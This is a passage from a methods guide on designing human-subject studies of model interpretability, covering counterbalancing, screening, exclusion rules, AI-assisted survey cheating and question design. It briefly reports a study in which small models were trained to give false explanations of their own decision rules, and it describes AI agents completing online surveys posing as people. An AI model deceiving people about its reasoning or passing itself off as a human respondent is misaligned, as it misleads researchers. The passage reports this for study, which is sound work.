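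The problem shrinks with more participants. With 46 people, as in Bastani and colleagues' study, a typical random split is about 26 to 20, and the same practice effect would produce a false difference of about 0.7 points. More conditions make the problem worse. Three models can be shown in six orders, and if 12 people each get one at random, there is a 56% chance that at least one order is never used.

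Counterbalancing fixes in advance how many people get each order. The researcher lists each order the same number of times, shuffles the list and gives the next entry to each person who arrives, so chance still decides who gets which order. *Ptolemy* (2026), a comparison of three interfaces for exploring data, did this with 12 participants. Two people got each of the six possible orders, so each interface came first four times, second four times and third four times.

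Showing three models in all six possible orders makes each model directly follow each of the others equally often. The three orders ABC, BCA and CAB would also put each model in every position, but B would directly follow A in two of them and A would never directly follow B. Anything people learned from A would then help them with B in particular.

*Argus* (2020), which describes a tool for planning experiments, points out that showing four models in all possible orders would require a multiple of 24 participants. A Latin square needs only a multiple of four, because it uses four orders in which each model appears once in every position. The square ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB works well because each model also directly follows each of the others once.

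The order of questions about a single model can matter too. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people who first saw a system get things right came to rely on it too much, and people who first saw errors underestimated it. The paper's own experiments, with 713 participants, found much smaller effects. Participants checked whether a box was around the face in a blurred photograph and moved it if not. Showing most of the correct boxes early rather than late had a small effect on how much participants agreed with the system within one session, and no effect across two sessions.

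That task allowed only six seconds per image, so its results may not apply well to questions that take a minute of reasoning. Shuffling the questions about each model into a new order for each participant prevents the problem and takes no extra effort.

### A schedule for three models and two question sets

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a tree (T), a rule list (L) and a decision set (S) using two sets of questions. The sets match in question type and difficulty but cover different patients. Each participant goes through the three models twice and, for each model, answers one set the first time and the other set the second time. "T1" means question set 1 about the tree.

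| Order of models | Participants who start with set 1 | Participants who start with set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T, L, S | T1 L2 S1 T2 L1 S2 | T2 L1 S2 T1 L2 S1 |
| T, S, L | T1 S2 L1 T2 S1 L2 | T2 S1 L2 T1 S2 L1 |
| L, T, S | L1 T2 S1 L2 T1 S2 | L2 T1 S2 L1 T2 S1 |
| L, S, T | L1 S2 T1 L2 S1 T2 | L2 S1 T2 L1 S2 T1 |
| S, T, L | S1 T2 L1 S2 T1 L2 | S2 T1 L2 S1 T2 L1 |
| S, L, T | S1 L2 T1 S2 L1 T2 | S2 L1 T2 S1 L2 T1 |

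The number of participants must be a multiple of 12 so that each sequence is used equally often. Across the 12 sequences, each model appears four times in each of the six positions, twice with each question set. Each participant answers both sets about every model, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't favour one model. With four questions per set, a participant gives 24 answers, which would take about 20 minutes at the speeds of the two people Bastani and colleagues timed.

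*Touvigation* (2026), a study of a navigation aid for blind and low-vision people, balanced three conditions and two rooms in a similar way. Six of its 12 participants started in each room, and each group of six covered all six orders of the conditions. Participants finished all three conditions in one room before moving to the other. When a study uses sets of questions instead of rooms, it is better to alternate the sets, as the table does, because someone who has just answered set 1 about the tree could otherwise repeat those answers for the list. Each set still comes up three times, so the models should give different answers to many of the questions, and participants should not learn which answers were right until the end.

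A simpler option is to keep the question sets in a fixed order and balance only the models. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) did this with three interfaces and three collections of documents. Each interface is still used with each collection equally often if every order of interfaces has the same number of participants. But a rise in scores could mean either that people improved or that the last collection was easier.

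If someone drops out, the next recruit should take over that person's sequence. In a study with more than 12 people, the researcher should shuffle each batch of 12 separately, so that the orders are used nearly equally often even if recruitment ends early.

### Checking for an order effect

A researcher should look separately at whether scores change over the session and whether the gap between models changes. Li and colleagues give a small made-up example that shows how to do both. Ten people receive treatments A and B, five in each order:

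| Order | Average in first round | Average in second round |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 30.6 (A) | 21.0 (B) |
| B then A | 22.2 (B) | 30.0 (A) |

The overall average falls from 26.4 to 25.5, which could be slight fatigue. This does not bias the comparison, because each treatment came second equally often. A's advantage is 8.4 in the first round (30.6 − 22.2) and 9.0 in the second (30.0 − 21.0). These are close, so there is no sign of unequal carryover, and their average, 8.7, is a reasonable estimate of the effect. With three models, the researcher can compare each pair in the same way, and also check whether the gaps narrow the second time participants go through the models.

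Ho and Min recommend comparing the two rounds in this way but warn against relying on it. The figures can differ by chance or agree because two biases cancel out. Small studies are especially hard to judge. In the schedule above, only four of 12 participants see each model first, so the check would detect only a very large effect.

If practice or fatigue changes scores by the same amount for every model, the researcher should keep all the data and include position in the order in the statistical analysis, so that these effects do not add noise to the comparison.

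It is better to choose the main analysis before collecting data, and then to report the gap between models in each round alongside it. Li and colleagues warn that results are biased if researchers wait until they have tested for carryover to decide whether to discard the later rounds and analyse the first as a between-participants study. If the gap depends on the order, the first round may have been a fluke, and the discarded rounds could have corrected it.

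A break between conditions helps with fatigue, and in medicine it gives a drug time to wear off, but it is much less useful against learning. A participant who has worked out what "otherwise" means in a rule list, or which features a forest uses, will still know it after the break. Li and colleagues note that a crossover trial is the wrong design for a treatment such as a vaccine, which permanently changes the recipient. Similarly, if what participants learn in one condition would help with one of the other conditions more than the rest, the researcher needs a new study with different people in each condition.

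## Choosing who answers

The same questions about the same decision tree can produce different results with machine-learning practitioners, students, doctors and members of an online panel, because these groups differ in what they already know and why they take part.

| Participants | Likely knowledge | Main difficulty | Whom the result speaks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Models, and often a favourite interpretation tool | Few people with little free time | People who build or check models |
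| Machine-learning students | The same concepts, with less experience of deployed models | Often all from one course or department | People with recent formal training |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | The subject, but often not the model | Few people, who may answer from medical knowledge instead of the tree | People who act on a model's predictions |
| Online panel members | Varied, usually little machine learning | Low effort and answers written by AI | The general public, on tasks that need no special training |

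Finding enough participants is often harder than paying them. For *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues gave ten practitioners a $40 gift card each for sessions that averaged 1.7 hours, or about $24 an hour. For *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, researchers paid panel members about $12 an hour. A half-hour study with 48 people would cost about $560 at the first rate or $290 at the second, plus any platform fees. But only 41 people answered Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' recruitment survey, while about 500 panel members responded to the legal researchers.

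The legal researchers also collected data from law students and lawyers. Recruiting several groups is the most direct way to test whether one group's results hold for the others.

Participants' prior knowledge can favour one condition. Machine-learning courses probably spend more time on decision trees than on rule lists, so some of the tree's advantage among the graduate students in Bastani and colleagues' study may have come from familiarity. Researchers can ask participants which formats they have used and check whether the advantage is smaller among those new to both.

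Participants' motivation matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation over one's own judgement. The four studies that found no such bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Most of the studies that found it used either workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, or experts on tasks unlike their jobs. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias.

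This comparison is rough. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found the bias but sort them into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Many of those studies also used harder prediction tasks. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that practitioners will use an interpretation the way MTurk workers do. By Ziadeh and Knoche's count, only 12 of 41 studies tested the domain experts the system was meant for.

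### Screening by tested skill

Ziadeh and Knoche recommend that researchers report knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI separately. A cardiologist and a data scientist are both experts, but they would struggle with different questions about a heart-disease model. Most studies measure expertise only by asking participants to rate themselves. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest adding facts that are more objective, such as education, years of experience, role and certifications.

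A person's job and experience don't show that they have a particular skill. The practitioners in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' study had between 1 and 20 years of experience, and on average they rated the role of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 7. Yet seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities, which are how likely each class is before considering the details of a case. Their ratings of specific concepts were a better warning of this than their jobs, since they rated their familiarity with posterior class probabilities, the chances after considering those details, at only 2.7.

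A short test is better evidence. Researchers could ask practitioners to calculate a model's accuracy from a small table of predictions and outcomes, or to say what is wrong with testing a model on its own training data. Someone who guesses on four questions has a 31% chance of getting at least three right if each question has two options, but only a 5% chance if each has four. A pass mark of three also excludes some capable people, since someone who gets 80% of such questions right will fail 18% of the time.

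The screening test should cover background skills, not the skill the study measures. If Bastani and colleagues had admitted only students who could follow a chain of "else if" rules, they would have excluded the people whose mistakes showed that rule lists are easy to misread. Researchers should also give the test before assigning participants to conditions and report how many people failed it. If 60 of 100 practitioners fail, the study's result applies only to practitioners like the 40 who passed.

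### Training before the test

People may get a question wrong because the interpretation is confusing or because nobody has told them how to read it. In a study of explanations based on weight of evidence, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used a tutorial to try to separate these causes.

Weight of evidence measures how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis over another. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, its weight of evidence for flu is log 2. The weight adds to the starting odds:

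log odds after the evidence = log odds before + weight of evidence

If one patient in ten has flu, the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 9 before anyone takes a temperature. A fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The fever is evidence for flu, but flu is still unlikely, so a reader who ignores the starting odds will draw the wrong conclusion.

The tutorial took about 40 minutes, and the researchers had revised it through several pilots. It combined text, equations and images with checkpoint questions, and used made-up medical data. In the main study, participants used the explanations to answer questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, so they could not reuse answers from the tutorial. They said what they were thinking as they worked. Two of the researchers had written an answer key in advance and accepted any answer that identified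 the key points, whatever its wording.

Participants spent a third of their tutorial time on prior class probabilities, yet most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They still gave correct answers to questions in the main study where these probabilities mattered. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the information indirectly, because the charts displayed it. Two participants gave wrong answers in the main study after confusing a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

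The checkpoint questions revealed a weakness that the main questions alone would have missed. But they would have made a poor entry requirement, because excluding everyone who struggled with prior probabilities would have removed seven of the ten participants, including people who could use the explanations. The study can't show how much the tutorial helped, because every participant took it.

A study that compares two formats should train both groups equally well on a model that does not appear in the test. The simplest way is to give both groups the same number of worked examples and practice questions, with feedback after each. If one format needs a longer tutorial, the researcher should report the extra time as a disadvantage of that format. The result then applies to people who have had the training, but a developer who opens an interpretation tool for the first time may not spend 40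 minutes learning how it works.

### Fixing exclusions in advance

Researchers often have good reasons to drop some participants, but a rule they choose after seeing the scores can create a false result. Suppose 50 people read a tree and average 76%, while another 50 read a rule list. Forty of the list readers average 80%, but the other ten get confused and average 20%, so the list group averages 68%. If the researcher drops those ten for "not trying", the list group's average rises to 80% and the list appears to beat the tree.

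These rules prevent most such problems:

- Write down every reason for exclusion, with exact thresholds, before collecting data, preferably in a public registration.
- Base exclusions on eligibility, attention checks and technical failures, never on scores in the main questions.
- Run the checks before people see their condition where possible, because a harder format may make more people fail them.
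- Decide how to treat people who leave partway through. If more people give up on the rule list, counting only those who finish makes the list look better than it is.
- Report how many people were excluded from each condition, and repeat the main analysis with everyone included.

### Participants who use AI

Online studies now need a rule for AI-generated answers. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a language model to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a panel. They consider the last kind much harder to run, because the better panels check identities and track behaviour over time. Two of the five authors work for or have advised Prolific, a panel company. The distinction is still useful, because account checks do little to stop a real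 person from showing a decision tree to a chatbot.

In a question-answering study, this kind of cheating can hide a real difference between formats. If a share q of participants hand the questions to a model that does equally well with both formats, then:

observed difference = (1 − q) × difference among people who answer for themselves

A true gap of 15 points would shrink to 13.8 points if 8% of participants did this and to 2.4 points if 84% did.

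Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025, with about 50 people on each. They found signs of AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. These are suspected cases, because they relied on copy-and-paste patterns and participants' own reports.

A larger preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found much less AI use. The researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026). They were looking for surveys completed by software, so their count would not include everyone who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood,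 who had shown that an AI agent could complete surveys, objected that nobody outside the company could test the tool.

The exact rates are uncertain, but both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on MTurk, so researchers should avoid it for this kind of study. There is also evidence on which checks work:

| Check | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Traditional attention checks | Caught 2.3% of AI agents, according to *Brief Commentary* (2026) |
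| Visual questions designed to be hard for AI | Caught 97.1% of the same agents |
| A video attention check | 98% of people passed, and 17% of agents, in a study cited in *Generative Gap Filling* |
| Asking people not to use AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance (Xu and Malkin) |
| Asking afterwards whether they used AI | Nobody on Prolific admitted it, but agents did in 61 of 63 completed surveys (Xu and Malkin) |
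| Removing the fastest responses | Suspected AI users were not faster, with a median of 10 minutes against 6 for others (Xu and Malkin) |

The visual and video checks look strongest against agents, but they may stop working as agents improve. When Xu and Malkin tested agents in February 2026, the results varied by product. Google's Gemini agent completed none of 90 surveys. Anthropic's Claude agent completed some, but none of the 30 that asked participants to answer without AI, while Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. Before each study, researchers should run current agents through their own survey to see which checks catch them.

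Xu and Malkin's best check for chatbot use was to record when participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted something for every open-ended question. They told participants about the recording and paid everyone, including those they suspected. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked badly, since at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

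These rules depend on written answers, because a participant who photographs a decision tree, asks a chatbot about it and clicks the right option leaves almost no evidence of having done so. A multiple-choice study should therefore ask participants to explain one or two of their answers in their own words, so that researchers have text to check.

Suspected AI users also did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% against 91%), although chatbots can easily answer it. Xu and Malkin suggest that these participants clicked through such questions carelessly. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, so the gap could be mostly due to differences between the two platforms. For studies with practitioners, live sessions with screen sharing avoid most of these problems and are practical for a small group.

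### Language models in place of people

Researchers can also give the questions to a language model on purpose. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, did this to compare methods that explain a text classifier through concepts, which are patterns inside the classifier that a person can describe in a few words. In one task, the classifier works out people's professions from short biographies, and a concept might be "dentistry, teeth". The language model stands in for the participant in three phases:

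1. It gets a description of the task and, in some conditions, the most important concepts for each profession.
2. It gets example biographies with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, without explanations, because these could give the outputs away.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this experiment, with different datasets, classifiers and explanations, for about $7. The same amount would pay one panel member for 35 minutes at $12 an hour. They presented the method as an approximation that could help justify paying for a study with people, not as a replacement for such studies.

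A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), broadly reproduced the original ranking of methods but found a serious weakness. When the class names were visible, the explanations changed the language models' predictions very little, and the models could often do well by solving the task themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from a condition with no explanations or examples, only the task description and class names. The researchers chose test cases on which the classifier was right half the time, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Scores in this condition were above 70% on several datasets. To score 70%, a language model must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct output (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably, some texts mislead both models in the same way.

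The quality of the explanation could also make little difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against dentist. Both methods had an average score of 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

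People also take this shortcut, as Hase and Bansal's undergraduates did before they saw any explanations, but language models can take it on a wider range of subjects.

The original experiment also included versions that hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that a language model would have to work out what each label meant. Poché and colleagues tested these versions with a control explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. It revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but gave no information about how the classifier recognised surgeons, and it scored higher than every real concept method. Revealing the names would probably help people too, so a human study that hides class names should include a similar control.

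They recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge, and testing several language models. Their own models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger ones may use explanations better.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and found larger effects. It saw a passage, a question and another model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The researchers repeated this for 1,204 pairs of questions and three models, with and without an explanation of the first answer:

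| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most important sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Important evidence, rewritten fluently by an AI | 2 |
| The most important word or short phrase | −1 to 1 |

Step-by-step reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to models that had not produced the reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning mainly helped GPT-5-mini understand the passage. Hong and Roth do not settle how closely such results match human understanding. There is reason for caution, because in their earlier study explanations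 helped language models far more than they helped people.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of general knowledge by inventing the rules. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following randomly generated decision trees. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, and some to give a false explanation based on irrelevant features. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and predicted the rest:

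| What the agent saw | Models trained to explain correctly | Models not trained to explain | Models trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and a feature attribution | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The attribution in the table comes from relevance patching, the best of the methods that examined the models' internals. Several more complicated methods made almost no difference.

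Zhong and colleagues knew the exact answers because they had planted the rules themselves. The rules were random, so the agent could not guess them from common sense. Scores still depended on how difficult the rules were. Among models not trained to explain, the agent with only ten decisions scored 94% when a rule used one feature, which left little room for improvement. It scored 57% when a rule used four, and none of the methods raised that above 61%.

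### What language models can replace

Language models are well suited to piloting a study. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can ask several models each question many times, with and without the interpretation. If they do equally well without it, the question probably tests general knowledge. If their answers differ from the answer key, the key may be wrong or the question ambiguous, as with Bastani and colleagues' question about which group high cholesterol would newly put at high risk. Language models can also help narrow dozens of explanation methods to the two or three worth testing with people. Poor results are a reason to examine a method more closely, not to reject it, since Poché and colleagues' models barely responded even to explanations that seemed informative.

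Language models can't show how long people take, when they get tired, how confident they feel or which of two formats they find easier. A pilot with language models also can't be relied on to reveal the mistakes that people will make. For example, if a model always stops at the first matching rule in a list, its answers wouldn't reveal that a third of graduate students misread the list.

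## Writing questions with one correct answer

Researchers learn little from a score if the question has two right answers, or if people can answer it without looking at the interpretation. Both faults are easiest to see in a model small enough to check completely. Suppose a model rates people as high or low risk from three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. Here it is as a rule list and as the equivalent decision tree:

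| Rule list | Decision tree |
|---|---|
| If A, high | Has A? Yes: high. No: go to B. |
| Else if B and C, high | Has B? No: low. Yes: go to C. |
| Else low | Has C? Yes: high. No: low. |

Only eight inputs are possible, so a researcher can run the model on all of them. In the next table, 1 means that the person has the feature, and the last column lists each feature for which changing that feature alone would reverse the prediction.

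| A | B | C | Prediction | Single changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Low | A or B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Low | A or C |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | High | B or C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | High | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | High | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | High | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | High | None |

The answer key for any question about this model follows from the table. The method also works for larger models, because a computer can list the combinations. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree had 15 yes-or-no tests, which allow at most 32,768 combinations. The same check on their rule list would have shown that the question about high cholesterol had a second right answer.

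### What each kind of question tests

| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What does the model predict for someone with B but not A or C? | Low |
| Counterfactual change | Someone has none of the features. Which one would they have to gain to become high risk? | A |
| Further facts needed | Someone does not have C. What else must you know to be sure of the prediction? | Only whether they have A |
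| For whom a feature matters | Exactly which people's predictions depend on B? | People with C but not A |
| Stated property | Can someone without A be high risk? | Yes |
| Finding an error | A log lists "B only, low", "A and C, high", "C only, high" and "A and B, high". Which entry cannot have come from this model? | "C only, high" |

In forward simulation, a person follows one path from top to bottom, while a counterfactual question requires following at least two paths and comparing them.

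The question about further facts tests whether people can tell which facts no longer matter. Someone reading the tree may ask for B as well as A, because the tree tests B before C. But without C, both of B's branches end in "low". Someone reading the list can see immediately that "B and C" has failed. The question may therefore be harder with the tree, and a comparison of formats should detect such a difference.

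People have to reason about the whole model to say for whom B matters or whether the model has some property. Finding an error also requires a standard to compare the model with, so "Where is this model wrong?" has no answer until the researcher supplies one. The standard could be a log with one altered entry or a guideline that nobody without A should be high risk. Under that guideline, the model's only mistake is rating the person with B and C but not A as high risk.

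### How hard each kind is

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They showed researchers, university staff and students decision trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects, and gave them four tasks with known answers:

- **Classify:** say which class an animal belongs to, given a list of its features.
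- **Explain:** say which features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which are irrelevant for the tree to put the animal in another class.
- **Validate:** say whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as that reptiles are aquatic and have no feathers.
- **Discover:** find an unusual feature of a class, such as laying eggs for a mammal, from the number of animals shown in each box.

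The "classify" task is forward simulation, the "explain" task is a counterfactual question, and the "validate" task is a question about a stated property. The "discover" task is closest to finding an error, since people look for cases that break the pattern. Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 did all four.

| Task | Everyone | Data-mining experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 97.6% | 99% | About 97% |
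| Explain | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 96.0% | Same as students | Same as experts |
| Discover | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

Almost everyone could classify an animal, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed the few wrong answers to random slips. A study that asks only such easy questions will probably find no difference in accuracy between two formats, even if one is much easier to use. Experts' and students' scores also differed on the harder tasks, by 13 points for "explain" and 25 for "discover".

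Within a task, the best guide to difficulty was question depth, which is how far down the tree a person must go to find the answer. In the example, the depth is one for anyone with A, two for people with neither A nor B, and three for everyone else. People took longer on deeper questions and rated them harder. They also made more mistakes on deeper questions in every task except "classify", but those differences were not statistically significant. Tree size mattered less, particularly when the answer was near the top.

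Negation had a larger effect than depth or size. People checked negated statements more slowly and less accurately than positive ones. The question "Is it true that nobody without A is high risk?" partly tests how well people handle two negatives. "Can someone without A be high risk?" is about the same property and is easier to read.

These results come from small trees, with at most 11 endpoints, and from a subject that everyone knows.

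### Questions with two right answers

Suppose a researcher asks, "Someone has B but not A or C. Which single change would make them high risk?" The intended answer might be gaining C, because the person would then match the second rule. But gaining A also works, because the person would then match the first rule. A participant who answers A has read the model correctly but gets no credit.

There are several ways to repair the question:

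- Start from someone with none of the features, so that A is the only answer.
- Say that A cannot change, so that C is the only answer.
- Ask which single change would leave the person at low risk. The only answer is losing B.
- Ask for every change that works, and give credit only for "A and C". With three boxes to tick or leave blank, the guessing rate is one in eight.

Changing the starting person is the simplest repair, but if the researcher uses only that one, every question has the same answer. For four of the eight people, exactly one change reverses the prediction, and that change is always A. Someone who had noticed only that A comes first would get every such question right. Using several of the repairs varies the correct answer.

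The "explain" task carries the same risk. Piltaver and colleagues' basic tree had seven endpoints for seven classes, so only one path led to each class. Their trees with nine or ten endpoints had to repeat at least one class, so there may be two ways to move an animal into a repeated class.

### Wrong options that reveal a misreading

A wrong answer is most useful when it shows what the person misunderstood. The researcher should list the mistakes that people might make, work out what answer each mistake would lead to, and use those answers as the wrong options. For "Exactly which people's predictions depend on B?", this gives:

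| Option | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| People with C but not A | The person read the rules correctly |
| Everyone with C | The person ignored "else" and applied the second rule to everybody |
| People with both A and C | The person read "else if" as "and if" |
| People with neither A nor C | The person read "B and C" as "B or C" |

If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, people were probably guessing. If most of them are "everyone with C", people were forgetting that earlier rules take precedence, as students did with decision lists in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study. A designer could respond to the second result by adding "and not A" to the rule, but an accuracy figure alone would give them little to act on.

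The question needs the word "exactly" because without it a participant could defend "everyone with C", a group that includes everyone for whom B matters. The options should also be about equally long and detailed, since people who are unsure tend to favour the one that looks most thorough. The best source of wrong options is a small pilot in which people answer in their own words, because they will make mistakes the researcher had not thought of.

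### Matching difficulty across conditions

Because the example list and tree are equivalent, every question about one has the same answer for the other. This avoids the main weakness of Bastani and colleagues' questions, which differed between formats. In a within-participants design, people would remember their answers, so the second format needs a disguised copy of the model with the same structure but new names and the two outputs swapped, such as "if F then low; else if D and E then low; else high".

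If the two formats have to describe different models, the researcher should match the questions on depth, negation, number of options and the kinds of mistake the wrong options represent.

A question's wording can also favour one condition. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two tools that teach non-experts how language models produce text. The PatchLens tool lets people view a model's internal states and move one into another run of the model. Transformer Explainer is an interactive guide to a model's components. Sixty-one people each used one tool and then took the same multiple-choice test.

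In PatchLens, "the cone" is the part of the display that could have influenced a selected cell. Someone who had used the other tool would not know the term, even if they understood the idea. A fair question would have to use ordinary words, such as "Which earlier words can affect the model's prediction at this point?" Lincroft and colleagues linked each question to a learning objective, which makes this fault easier to find. A reviewer can check whether someone could meet the objective but fail the question because they don't know a term.

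Shared vocabulary is not enough for a direct comparison if the two groups learned different things. Lincroft and colleagues note that no existing tool offered the matched content such a comparison needs. Their test results were inconclusive, which they treat as evidence about what such a test measures, not as a sign that the tools teach equally well.

### Keeping prior knowledge out

One of Piltaver and colleagues' "classify" questions describes an animal that has hair and four legs and produces milk. A participant can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree. The researchers chose animals so that no participant would struggle with an unfamiliar subject, but some of the 97.6% accuracy may reflect knowledge of animals instead of skill at reading trees.

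Meaningless feature names such as A, B and C remove this problem but make the model harder to follow. Most participants who compared a tree with meaningful names to one with meaningless names found the first easier to understand. Results from a study with meaningless names may also generalize poorly to practitioners' work, where features have real names and people have expectations about them.

A good compromise is to use real names but choose cases so that common sense gives the wrong answer to half the questions. If A is "takes vitamins" and B is "smokes", most people will expect a smoker who takes no vitamins to be at higher risk than a non-smoker who takes them, but the model gives the opposite answer if the smoker lacks C. With two options per question, someone who relies on common sense would then do no better than someone who guesses. If every answer were surprising, participants would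 soon learn to choose whichever option seems less likely.

To check whether this has worked, the researcher can give the questions to a few people without the interpretation. They should do no better than guessing.

### Correcting for guessing

If a question has k options and people who don't know the answer choose at random, the guessing rate g is 1/k. When a share s of participants know the answer and the rest guess, the share who get it right is s + (1 − s)g. Rearranging gives:

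share who know = (share correct − g) / (1 − g)

If the six example questions had 2, 3, 4, 4, 2 and 4 options, someone guessing at random would get about 35% right on average. After correcting for guessing, a group that got 80% right would know about 69% of the answers, and a group that got 70% right would know about 54%. The correction widens the gap between them from 10 points to 15. It doesn't change which group is ahead or strengthen the evidence for a difference, because the same formula applies to both.

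Correcting for guessing matters more when questions have different numbers of options. In Piltaver and colleagues' study, people chose from seven classes in the "classify" task and between "yes" and "no" in the "validate" task. Their accuracy was 97.6% on "classify" and 96.0% on "validate". The correction lowers these figures to 97.2% and 92.0%, which widens the gap from 1.6 to 5.2 points.

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or choose at random, but many do neither. Someone who always misreads "else" will pick the same wrong option and do worse than someone who guesses. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected scores and the guessing rate alongside any corrected scores.

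If participants can skip questions, cautious people will score lower than bold people who know just as much. The simplest solution is to ask everyone to answer every question. Otherwise, researchers can give g points for each skipped question, where g is the average score for a guess.

### Scoring against the model instead of the truth

As in any forward simulation, the correct answer is the model's output, so for the person with B and C but not A it is "high", even if that person is healthy.

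Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, report a pilot study that shows how much the choice of key can matter. Thirty-three people saw explanations of how image classifiers identified birds. Grad-CAM, one of the four methods, produces a heatmap of the regions that influenced the prediction. The others explain it through parts of the bird or patches of the image, and IsoPartFormer is the researchers' own. The study reports how often people picked the bird's true species from four candidates, and how often they predicted the model's decision:

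| Method | True species, all birds | True species, when the model was right | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

Grad-CAM is one answer ahead of ProtoViT on the true species but eight answers, or eight percentage points, behind on the model's decision. Each person answered three questions per method, so each percentage is based on 99 answers, or fewer in the column for birds the model got right. Tomczyk and colleagues report only one significant difference, between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer, so the ranking of the other methods is uncertain. Still, a researcher who used the wrong answer key could clearly reach a different conclusion about Grad-CAM.

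If a study counts only the birds that the model identified correctly, a birdwatcher who ignores the explanation can do as well as someone who reads it carefully, because the model's answer is also the true species. The two answers differ only when the model is wrong, so Hase and Bansal made sure that the model got half of their test cases wrong.

The answer key does need the true label when the question is whether the model is right. In another task, Tomczyk and colleagues showed people a prediction and asked whether it was correct. The score was the average of the share of correct predictions that people accepted and the share of incorrect ones that they rejected. Someone who accepts every prediction therefore scores 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, however often the model is wrong.

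### When the correct answer is "cannot be inferred"

People can read an interpretation correctly and still overestimate what can be inferred from it. Researchers can detect this by including questions that cannot be answered from the interpretation, with "cannot be inferred" as an option.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 online participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk. For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to mark only one of them true or false. For example, a chart of feature importance showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not in which direction. Participants could work out from it whether insulin affected the predictions,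 but not whether a higher age would raise the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | Correct when the answer was "cannot infer" |
|---|---|---|
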